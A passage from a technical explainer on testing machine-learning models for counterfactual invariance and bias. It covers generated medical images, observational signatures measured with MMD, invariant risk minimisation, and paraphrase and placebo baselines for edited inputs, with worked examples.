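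Suppose the classifier treats positive and negative reviews alike but gives a different answer for neutral ones. It would pass the test on every edited pair made from a positive review, although it is not counterfactually invariant. Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, invariance to edits based on the single most likely context is weaker than full counterfactual invariance. Their theorem concerns edited examples added to training data, but a test that uses the same pairs would miss the same failures, whether a human or a model made the edits.

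The remedy is to sample from the possible explanations in proportion to their probability. Of 20 edits to positive reviews, about two should then be neutral. In a structural causal model, this means drawing several values of u for each image during abduction. Sampling will produce the neutral version only if the generator assigns sarcasm a realistic probability.

### Sixteen versions of each patient

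Ibrahim and colleagues built a complete test procedure around generated X-rays and called it counterfactual marginalisation. For each patient, they generated 16 X-rays, one for every combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and ran a pleural effusion classifier on all of them.

Let Lᵢ(a) be the classifier's loss on version a of patient i, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer. With N patients, three of their measures are:

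average risk = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/16) Σₐ Lᵢ(a)

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ (share of the 16 versions on which the decision differs from that on the real X-ray)

tail risk = (1/N) Σᵢ (mean loss over the worst fraction α of patient i's versions)

Suppose a patient has an effusion, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8 on the real X-ray and on 12 of the 16 generated versions, but 0.4 on the other four. The losses are 0.22 and 0.92 respectively, so this patient's average risk is 0.40. With α at 25%, the tail risk is the mean of the four worst losses, 0.92. The decision differs from the one on the real X-ray for 4 of the 16 versions, a flip rate of 25%. Comparing the generated versions with each other would raise the flip rate to 40%, because the decision differs in 48 of their 120 pairs. Two laboratories would therefore need to calculate flip rates the same way before comparing them.

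The main test set had 5,180 X-rays, which required 82,880 generated images. Generating them on one processor would take about two hours at 12 images a second, the speed Bender and Morik measured on faces, but 48 days at 50 seconds an image. Many of the slow methods adjust each image separately, step by step, until the classifier's decision changes. Bender and Morik instead convert the image to a list of numbers, reverse one component and decode the result.

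To test whether their measures detect bias, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced bias in three ways, each at three strengths. They added 0.5, 1 or 2 to the classifier's log-odds for women. They trained other classifiers on data from which they had removed 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with effusions and the women without them, and a third set on data in which older patients were more likely to have effusions. The table compares the average risk with the ordinary risk, which is the mean loss on the real X-rays alone. Cells with three figures list them from the weakest bias to the strongest.

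| Planted bias | Ordinary risk | Average risk over 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| Added to log-odds for women | 0.445, 0.443, 0.502 | 0.724, 0.771, 0.919 |
| Sex linked to disease in training | 0.453, 0.452, 0.443 | 0.687, 0.699, 0.699 |
| Age linked to disease in training | 0.494, 0.509, 0.512 | 0.750, 0.754, 0.758 |

Each type of bias increases from none to its strongest level in three steps, making nine steps in total. Over three repetitions, the average risk rose in a mean of 8.66 of the nine steps and the ordinary risk in 6.33. A measure that moved at random would rise in about 4.5. On a second dataset, the figures were 8.00 and 7.00. For classifiers trained on the first dataset and tested on the second, they were 8.33 and 6.66.

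The average risk clearly separated the classifiers with planted bias from the one without, but it barely distinguished the different strengths of bias learned in training. Counting steps hides this, because a rise from 0.750 to 0.754 counts as much as one from 0.594 to 0.750. The ordinary risk was also a weak baseline. The test set had equal shares of men and women with effusions, so comparing the average prediction for each sex would have revealed the number added for women. That number depended on the recorded sex, not the pixels, so those three steps are weak evidence about the quality of the images.

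The results for the classifier with no planted bias are harder to interpret. Its risk rose from 0.444 on real X-rays to 0.594 on generated ones, which could reflect natural sensitivity to age and sex, flaws in the images, or both. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested it on the second dataset, its flip rate was 14.3%. Planting the strongest sex bias raised the flip rate only to 15.8%, and planting the strongest age bias raised it to 17.4%. Most of the flips in the biased classifiers therefore had some cause other than the planted bias.

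Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the measures that need no diagnoses, such as the flip rate, correlated strongly with gaps in accuracy between patient groups, across 21 combinations of classifier and training run. A hospital could use such a measure to look for a problem before its doctors have labelled a test set.

In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) designed a statistical test for whether a chest X-ray classifier depends on a sensitive attribute A. They train a diffusion model that encodes an X-ray as features Z that contain as little information as possible about A. They then estimate the classifier's average output given both Z and A, and its average output given Z alone. The two should agree if the classifier does not depend on A, and a paired t-test measures the evidence that they differ. The result is valid only if Z captures everything else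 that could confound the comparison. Because the test compares averages, it could also miss changes that cancel out between patients with the same Z.

### Smaller sampling errors and the risk of bias

Generated versions can also make estimates for small groups more precise. Suppose a test set has n patients, m of whom belong to a rare group, and the tester wants the classifier's average prediction for that group. If predictions within the group have variance σ², the average over its real members has variance

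σ² / m.

Ibrahim and colleagues instead generate a version of every patient as a member of the group and average over all n. If the causal model is correct, this average has variance of at most

(σ² + s²) / n,

where s² is the extra variance from randomness in the generator. With 100 group members among 5,000 patients, and σ and s both equal to 0.3, the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.006. Ibrahim and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which each patient receives both treatments, which removes much of the variation between patients.

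The argument depends heavily on the generator being correct. If its images shift the classifier's predictions by 0.05 on average, the estimate is wrong by about eight times its standard error, and adding patients shrinks the standard error without correcting the estimate. The generator also has the fewest real images to learn from for rare groups. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend validating the generator and testing on external data.

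A tester can partly check for such a shift by comparing the average prediction on generated members of the group with the average on comparable real members. Stammel and colleagues compared their generated tests with real hospital data. But matching averages cannot validate the flip rate. Both models of the two scanners reproduce every average exactly, yet under one model none of the diagnoses change and under the other all of them do.

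## The case for using data as collected

Testers can rarely check a generated counterfactual against a real one, so some researchers avoid making counterfactuals. A model that ignores the background should behave in certain ways on ordinary photographs, and a tester can look for that behaviour in existing ones. The test requires correct labels and a record of the nuisance factor or a proxy for it, such as a review's star rating as a proxy for the reviewer's sentiment. Every input is real, so the model cannot be reacting to an edge left by pasting or a generator's mistake.

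### Observational signatures

An *observational signature* is a statistical pattern in ordinary data that a counterfactually invariant model must show. Veitch and colleagues proved which pattern to look for in three situations. In their notation, ⟂ means "is independent of", and "| Y" means "among cases with the same label Y".

| How the data arose | Signature |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) ⟂ Z \| Y |
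| The input causes the label, and a common cause links Z and Y | f(X) ⟂ Z |
| The input causes the label, and the way the data were selected links Z and Y | f(X) ⟂ Z \| Y |

Photographs belong in the first row because the animal is there before the camera records it. An invariant model's scores must have the same distribution for cows photographed on grass as for cows photographed on sand, and the same is true for camels.

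Votes on whether a product review is helpful belong in the second or third row, because readers vote after reading the text. The second row applies if, for example, people who buy books tend to write happier reviews and give more helpful votes. The model's scores must then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, whatever the votes. The third row would apply if a website deleted reviews that were both negative and unhelpful. It also requires assuming that the parts of the text affected by sentiment give no further information about helpfulness once we know the sentiment and the rest of the text.

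A tester who gets the causal direction wrong can reject a perfect model. Suppose 90% of the photographs on grass and 10% of those on sand show cows. A classifier that uses only the animal and is always right outputs "cow" for 90% of the grass photographs and 10% of the sand ones. It passes the correct test, because it outputs "cow" for every cow on either background. But it badly fails the test in the second row, and a developer could make it pass only by making it less accurate.

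The conditional test can also produce the opposite error, failing a model that ignores sentiment. Suppose all book reviews are positive and all other reviews are negative, half of each group is detailed, and readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A model that looks only at the amount of detail outputs "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it outputs "helpful" for half the positive ones and all the negative ones, so it fails the test.

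The tester has to learn the causal direction between text and label from how people produced the data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label caused the text. If they had labelled existing sentences instead, the text would have caused the label.

### Measuring a violation

Veitch and colleagues measure departures from a signature with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It compares how similar the scores are within each group with how similar they are across groups. If a and a′ are random scores from one group and b and b′ are random scores from the other,

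MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E is an average and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a suitable k, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It can therefore detect a difference in spread even when the averages match.

For example, let k(s, t) = exp(−10(s − t)²), and suppose two cows on grass score 0.9 and 1.0 while two cows on sand score 0.4 and 0.5. The average similarity is 0.952 within each group, counting each score's similarity to itself, and 0.098 across groups. MMD² is 0.952 + 0.952 − 2 × 0.098 = 1.708. For the conditional signature, the tester calculates the MMD separately for cows and camels and adds the results. Small samples rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, so the tester can shuffle the background labels among the cows many times to see how large the MMD gets by chance.

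Veitch and colleagues trained language models with the MMD as a penalty to test whether a better signature means better invariance. They first used their clothing reviews with altered spellings, where every counterfactual pair is available. The conditional penalty, which matches the causal direction of those data, cut the flip rate to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The other penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and greatly reduced accuracy when made strong enough to work.

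The next experiment used natural data. The model predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and the nuisance factor was the reviewer's sentiment. Swapping positive and negative adjectives gave approximate counterfactual pairs. Models with a lower conditional MMD changed their scores less on these pairs, but penalising the wrong MMD made the models more sensitive to the swaps. This is good evidence that the signature can track invariance in practice, although the adjective swaps are a substitute for real counterfactuals.

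Other researchers have used the same signatures with different measures and models. *DISCO* (2025) enforces the conditional signature using conditional distance correlation. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies both kinds to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its conditional version separates the answers people chose from those they rejected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against the length of chosen answers to mathematical questions. A rising line suggests that the reward model favours length, but longer answers may also be more complete.

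This ambiguity affects signatures in general. The theorem assumes that the parts of the input unaffected by the nuisance factor are also statistically independent of it. If the cows on sand are from a rarer breed, a classifier that gives that breed lower scores will fail the test even if it does not use the background. Veitch and colleagues call their procedure overly conservative in such cases.

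### Passing without being invariant

A model can also pass the test perfectly and fail on every counterfactual pair, as in the coin-flip example from Fawkes and Evans. To adapt it to photographs, suppose they all show cows. Let Z be the background (0 for grass, 1 for sand) and U the direction the cow faces (0 for left, 1 for right), both independent fair coin flips. The model outputs Z XOR U, which is 1 ("cow") when Z and U differ and 0 ("camel") when they match.

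| Background Z | Direction U | Output | Output with the other background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model outputs "cow" half the time on each background, so the MMD is zero, but its flip rate is 100%. A model that outputs U has the same distribution of outputs on each background and a flip rate of zero, so the signature can't be used to distinguish the two models, even with more photographs.

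A tester who had recorded U could catch the problem by comparing only cows that face the same way. Among those facing left, the model outputs "camel" for every cow on grass and "cow" for every cow on sand. But this works only for features that someone thought to record.

An exact XOR is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation does occur, as in the triage test by Young and Matthews.

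Fawkes and Evans worked out how much the flip rate can vary when the signature holds and the output and the factor Z each have two values. Every case is then one of four types: the output is always 0, always 1, the same as Z, or the opposite of Z. Ordinary data show how often the output is 1 for each value of Z, but not how many cases of each type there are. If the output is 1 with probability p for both values of Z, their formula implies that the flip rate can be anything from zero to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. That range is 0 to 100% for p = 0.5 and 0 to 20% for p = 0.9.

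They proved that, in general, no set of independences limits how often the output stays the same. This is the more serious result for a tester, because a model can satisfy all the independences and still have any flip rate. They also showed that, for discrete data, exactly invariant models make up a vanishingly small part of the models that satisfy the independences, as a single point does on a line. This result is less worrying because a model that changes its answer in one case in a million also counts as not invariant, and because trained models are not random draws from the set of possible models.

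### Accuracy by group

The example with p = 0.9 suggests a simpler test. If a classifier recognises 90% of cows on grass and 90% of cows on sand, its flip rate for cows between those two backgrounds is at most 20%, the sum of the two error rates. This is because each flip means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. With error rates of 1% and 2%, the limit is 3%. The limit assumes that the cows on sand are otherwise like the cows on grass, but the test does rule out the XOR model, which is wrong about half the cows on each background.

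For this test, the tester divides the data into groups by label and nuisance factor, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and measures accuracy in each. The lowest of these accuracies is the *worst-group accuracy*. Real examples of the rare groups are especially useful because they show how a shortcut fails on unedited images. For one photograph of cows by the waves used by Beery and colleagues, a commercial classifier's top five labels included "mammal", "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

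Averages can easily hide such failures. In MNLI, sentence pairs with a negation word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, so a model can use the word as a shortcut. Veitch and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by whether they contained a negation word. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The other penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

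Rare cases are hard to find in sufficient numbers. If a test set has 20 cows on sand and the classifier recognises 16 of them, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The shortage is much worse for combinations of rare factors. Suppose 5% of cow photographs have an unusual background, 5% have unusual lighting and 5% have an unusual camera angle, all independently. Out of 100,000 cow photographs, 5,000 have the unusual background, 250 also have the unusual lighting, and only about a dozen have all three.

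Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs show the same problem with just one factor, location. The dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 locations, labeled with 15 kinds of animal or as empty. That makes 320 groups, which average 181 pictures each. But a few species dominate at each location, and those species vary by location, so many groups are far smaller than the average.

Group comparisons also leave the cause of a failure uncertain. Beery and colleagues cropped their pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background. This more than halved the error rates, to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The remaining gap could come from lighting, camera type, the animals themselves or the strip of background left in each crop. More distant places differ in even more ways. *WildIng* (2026) uses these American pictures alongside others from the Serengeti, where the landscape,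 cameras and many of the species are different.

### Invariance across environments

Signatures and group accuracies both require someone to name and record the nuisance factor. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only a record of which environment each example came from. It assumes that a shortcut usually works better in some environments than in others, while the real features of a cow are equally informative in all of them.

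The method splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. It looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment. If Φ includes the background, the best w will usually depend on how closely the background matches the label in each country, and the condition will fail. A tester can check an existing model in a similar way, by fitting the best classifier on its features separately in each environment and comparing the results.

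Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two numerical inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

X₁ = random noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + random noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. The two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y in each.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
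| X₂ only | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the rule based on X₁ is the same in both environments. Ordinary training would not produce it, because its mean squared error in the first environment is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both inputs. But if a new environment fixes X₂ at one million, the rule that uses both inputs is wrong by about 909,000, while the rule based on X₁ works as well as before.

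Veitch and colleagues point out that invariance across environments differs from counterfactual invariance, which concerns individual cases and can be defined within one environment. Classifiers that match across environments show that a relationship is stable on average in those environments, but not whether the prediction for a particular cow would change if the background were different.

### How many environments are enough

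Two environments are enough in that example, but more may be needed when there are more unstable features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment and d others, the environmental features, have a relationship that varies. They assumed a linear model and unlimited data from each environment. Under mild conditions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, a predictor that uses the environmental features can generally meet IRM's condition with a lower training loss than the invariant one, so IRM selects it.

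For example, suppose the surroundings have two features, greenness and brightness, with equal and independent noise, and the averages for camels are always the negatives of those for cows. In one country, cows average 1 for greenness and 2 for brightness. In another, they average 2 and 1. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so the best classifier that uses the sum is the same in both and meets IRM's criterion for invariance. Data from a third country where cows average 1 and 0 would show that the sum is unstable too, because it averages only 1 for cows there.

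Each environment removes about one way of combining the unstable features. If ten factors with five values each shift the features in 40 independent directions, a developer would need at least 41 environments, such as 41 hospitals, while 40 perfect counterfactual pairs would be enough for a linear model. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that a number of environments roughly proportional to the input size is sufficient. They called this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

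For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more basic problem: a predictor can almost perfectly satisfy the practical version of IRM and still behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. The predictor they constructed uses only the invariant features on inputs like those in the training environments, and all features on other inputs. If the environmental features predict the wrong label in the new environment, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it, but no test confined to the original environments could reliably detect it.

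### The record of invariant training

IRM's condition is hard to enforce directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a practical version. It multiplies the model's output by a number w and penalises the model if moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that this weaker condition can accept models that are not invariant.

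Their example has two clues to a label, such as the shape of a digit and its colour. The shape is misleading 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour is misleading 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a new environment where the colour is misleading 90% of the time, they calculated a loss of 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version of IRM, which relied on colour more than ordinary training did. Adding any number of training environments where the colour is misleading less than 28% of the time would not change this.

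The practical version of IRM finds the invariant predictor in the original example, where the colour is a better clue than the shape during training. The failure was also less clear in neural networks than in the calculation, and IRM and ordinary training did about equally well in one experiment. But a developer would not know in advance which situation applied. Kamath and colleagues also found that small sampling errors can leave no useful predictor that exactly meets the invariance condition, because no relationship is exactly the same in two finite datasets.

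Lopez-Paz, who helped to invent IRM, wrote in December 2026 that evidence of its superiority over ordinary training "was limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and to how little information a label contains. The label "waterbird", for example, does not show whether the model relied on the bird or the water. He suggests that language models may do better because their written reasoning could show what they relied on, if it faithfully reflects how they reached their answers.

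*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) supports his assessment. It compared 18 training methods on text from different sources, such as clinical notes from different places. Documents were selected, but not edited, so that the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the reverse during testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy under this reversal, averaged over three datasets.

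| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 |
| MMD penalty | 0.58 |
| IRM | 0.59 |
| Downsampling | 0.65 |

The first three are too close to tell apart, since results on a single dataset typically varied by several hundredths between runs. A signature can still be useful for testing even if training on it achieves little. But a developer cannot assume the penalty has worked, and ordinary test scores may not show when it has failed. When Tan and colleagues repeated ordinary training with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal.

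Downsampling, the best method in the table, discards examples until the label is equally common in every source. It works only if the rare groups are large enough. A collection of 10,000 photographs with 100 cows on sand would shrink to 400 if all four combinations of animal and background had to be the same size. With hundreds of rare medical conditions to balance, the rarest one limits how much data remains, a problem Tan and colleagues call the "curse of rarity."

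## Whether a changed answer comes from the factor or from the edit

Ordinary data cannot show how a model would treat the same case with a different background or name, so testers usually edit the case to find out. But every edit changes more than the factor it targets. Pasting a cow onto sand leaves an outline around the cow, and replacing "he" with "she" changes the wording as well as the gender. If the model's answer then changes, it may be because of the factor, or because the model reacts to any edit of that size.

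Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis. They had already removed the questions where gender matters clinically. A small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the gendered words, and on 14.1% when they left the gender alone and had another language model reword one sentence. The gap is about 7 questions, which chance could easily produce.

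A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The 1.4 percentage-point difference is statistically significant, but much smaller than the gender effect one would infer from the 7.4% alone.

The rewording is a *baseline edit*, a harmless change of similar size used to measure how much a model reacts to any edit. Same-class backgrounds serve as the baseline edit for pasted photographs.

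### Compound treatments

In medical statistics, a *compound treatment* is one that comes in several versions. Exercise, for example, has no single effect on health if some patients swim and others lift weights. Yang and colleagues argue that edits to text have the same problem. A tester can make a patient female by changing the word "male" to "female", the pronouns or the first name, and each edit alters different words. The "effect of gender" on a diagnosis is therefore a single number only if the tester specifies which edit was used.

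One remedy is to specify the edit exactly, but the test then measures the effect of particular words rather than of gender. Another is to make the change in several ways and check that the effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead accept an average effect across the versions they used, and test whether it exceeds the effect of a harmless edit.

The harmless edit has to change as much of the text as the targeted edit does. In a test on 100 patient descriptions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a small Llama model's answers about whether the patient could manage at home, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed, and gave a language model up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share.

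In one description, only "28F" indicates the patient's gender, so the swap changes one token out of 58. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might take to be slightly worse. If paraphrases change the meaning, the baseline is too high and the test can miss a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result shows only that the two kinds of edit are hard to tell apart.

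### A paired comparison

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient should see a doctor. The table below gives invented estimates for five male patients, first from the original notes, then with the gender swapped to female, then with a matched paraphrase. The last three columns give the absolute size of each change and the difference between the two sizes.

| Patient | Original | Swapped | Paraphrased | Change from swap | Change from paraphrase | Difference |
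|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only patient B's decision changes, and it changes under both edits, so both flip rates are 20%. A paired t-test uses the last column, which has a mean of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.0114:

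t = 0.006 / (0.0114 / √5) = 1.2.

With five cases, t would have to exceed 2.13 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. These data therefore give no good evidence that the swap changes the estimates more than a paraphrase does. Pairing compares each case with itself, which helps because some cases are sensitive to any edit.

The changes do differ in direction. The swap lowered the estimate for all five patients, while the paraphrases raised it for three and lowered it for two. Subtracting the paraphrased estimate from the swapped one gives −0.15, −0.02, −0.08, 0.01 and −0.11, with a mean of −0.07 and a t of −2.4, which is significant. Swapping gender changes the estimate about as much as rewording does, but the model consistently rates women as less in need of a doctor.

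Yang and colleagues use both kinds of test. To measure the size of a change, they mainly use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's original probabilities P and its new ones Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log(Q(k) / M(k)),

where k runs over the possible answers and M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most 1 with logarithms to base 2. It registers a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which the flip rate ignores, and in simulations it detected effects of moderate size that the flip rate usually missed.

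### Which effects exceed the baseline

Yang and colleagues used these tests to re-examine MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark. Gourabathina and colleagues, who created it, had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and two Llama models. The four targeted edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or added expressive language such as exclamations. They ran one test for each combination of edit, question, model and five measures of change, for a total of 120.

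After correction for multiple testing, only 5 of the 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

The five positive results are less secure than they seem after the correction. Expressive rewrites typically changed more than half of the tokens, and the paraphrasing model often could not change that many, so some of the baseline edits were too small. Yang and colleagues think most of the shortfalls were too slight to explain the result. For the gender edits, 196 of the 200 paraphrases matched the size of the edit almost exactly.

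Running the same prompt several times is a weaker control, because it measures only the randomness in the model's answers. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of the edit exceeded this randomness in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but exceeded the paraphrase baseline as well in only two of those 14.

To check that their tests could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. This shows only that the tests can detect very large effects, and a sample of 100 descriptions could still miss a modest effect of gender.

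Their experiment on occupations is more convincing. They gave models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49 on average, far more than chance would produce. The model's log-odds varied so widely between biographies that a shift of that size rarely changed its answer. The bias would matter more to someone who ranked candidates by the model's scores.

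Yang and colleagues also used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. They found that none of 14 such changes in race, gender or age produced a shift that exceeded the paraphrase baseline. However, these tests compared only the size of the shifts, so they could miss a consistent direction, as in the invented table. The average shift of 1.00 could still reflect a real preference.

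### Why an unstable model still fails

A hospital probably should not use a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses after a harmless rewording, whether or not the model is biased. A model that changes its answer when the factor changes violates counterfactual invariance, even if it is also sensitive to other edits. The baseline affects only what the tester can say about the cause. The table shows which result supports which claim.

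| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping gender words changes the answers | More flips than repeated runs produce | 14.9% of exam answers flipped |
| Gender words matter more than other words | More change than under matched paraphrases | No clear difference in the smaller exam model |
| The model associates a job with one gender | Changes in a consistent direction | Log-odds of "professor" fell by 0.49 for women |

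The tester also can't subtract one flip rate from the other and conclude that gender changed the answer on only 0.8% of the questions. The two edits may flip different questions, and a paraphrase has effects that the gender swap does not.

The cause of a changed answer matters because the remedies differ. If rewording a question shifts a model's answers in no particular direction, a developer can ask each question in several wordings and take the majority answer. This would not remove a consistent preference for one gender, because the preference would affect the answers to every wording.

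### Baseline edits in images

For images, a tester can make a harmless "placebo" edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Mohammad and Younis did this when they erased objects from photographs and asked models whether the objects were there. On the two models they checked, the placebo edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so most of the change came from the missing object.

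Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used a closely matched control. They erased a lesion from each of 219 medical images with a tool that fills in the gap. In a second copy, they left the lesion alone and used the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere. Their main score is

P(model denies the lesion | lesion erased) − P(model denies the lesion | control edit),

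where a model that refers the case to someone else also counts as denying the lesion. A model that says "absent" whenever it detects editing scores zero, as does one that always gives the same answer. Nine commercial models, including several of the strongest from late 2026, scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

The control also exposed a fault in training. A model trained on erased lesions without control edits wrongly classified 43.2% of intact lesions as absent when a tool not used in training had edited another part of the image. Adding control edits to the training data reduced this to 16.0%. The first model had apparently learned, in part, to treat signs of editing as evidence that the lesion was gone.

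### Checking with a second editor

A tester can also repeat the test with a different editor. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) used this check in a study of which objects matter most to a description. The study used Google's Nano Banana 2 to remove objects one at a time from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited images, and compared how much each removal changed the descriptions written by people and by 19 models. The models agreed with people about the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. The models' descriptions also depended more on an object's size than people's did.

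The way Nano Banana 2 fills the gaps left by removed objects might have caused these differences. Wen and colleagues therefore removed the same objects again with MAT, an older model that works on a different principle and sometimes leaves visible faults. All 19 models still agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other, and they still relied more on size. The comparison apparently reused people's descriptions of the first set of images, so it tested only how the new editor affected the models.

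If a result holds with both editors, a quirk of one of them, such as a texture that only Nano Banana 2 leaves behind, is unlikely to explain it, but the editors may still share faults. Wen and colleagues gave both editors the same outlines, so any error in an outline affected both sets of images. Removing a large object also replaces more of the picture than removing a small one, whichever editor does it. Two generators can even produce the same wrong counterfactual, since ordinary data rarely determine the right one.

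In the medical images, the two editors shared a fault, since both often failed to remove the lesion completely. Gurram and colleagues asked two specialists to check samples of the erased images, and the specialists still saw the lesion in 16 of 36 images from one editor and 17 of 36 from the other. Bad erasures explain only some of the commercial models' errors, because the models still reported the lesion in 43% of cases on the 20 images the specialists accepted from the first editor.

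A result that holds across four image-editing tools may not hold on unedited images. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images, and it scored higher than three leading commercial models on images from all four tools, including two that were not used in its training. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without, it scored 0.243, the same as before this training.

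Testers who use a second editor can also check whether both editors flip the same cases. Suppose each editor changes the decision on 100 of 1,000 photographs. If unrelated faults caused the flips, about 10 photographs would flip under both editors. If the new background caused all of them, the same 100 would flip both times. An overlap of 60 would suggest a shared cause, but that cause could be that the photographs were near the decision threshold, where any edit can change the answer. A baseline edit on the same photographs would help show whether the new background or closeness to the threshold caused the shared flips.

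### Edits that change the right answer

An edit can also change the right answer, so a changed answer may be correct. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore labelled each pair before the test. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. A language model then sorted the pairs using a policy that the researchers had developed with experts.

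| Should the answer change? | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Yes | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

About a third of the pairs are therefore unsuitable for a simple flip-rate test. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on contestable judgements about when race or gender should matter.

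The prompts ask for open-ended answers, which can differ in wording without differing in substance. Three language models therefore score each answer from 0 to 4 on four criteria: whether its advice, its assumptions about ability, and its tone would each stay the same for the other group, and whether it avoids unprompted comments about race or gender. Each judge is given only one answer and has to infer what the other would be. The three judges gave identical scores 81% of the time on pairs where the answer should not change. But most scores were near the maximum, so agreement was only fair after correcting for chance.

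Demir and colleagues also compare the scores that a reward model gives the answers. The same problem arises here, because the scores may depend on the edited prompt instead of the answer. When they paired identical answers with both versions of a prompt, the model scored them higher under the white version 69% of the time and under the male version 74% of the time. To avoid this bias, they take the answer written for a man, swap its gendered words, and score it under the woman's prompt alongside the answer written for her. Any gap should then come from the answers, as long as the word swap has not damaged the edited one.

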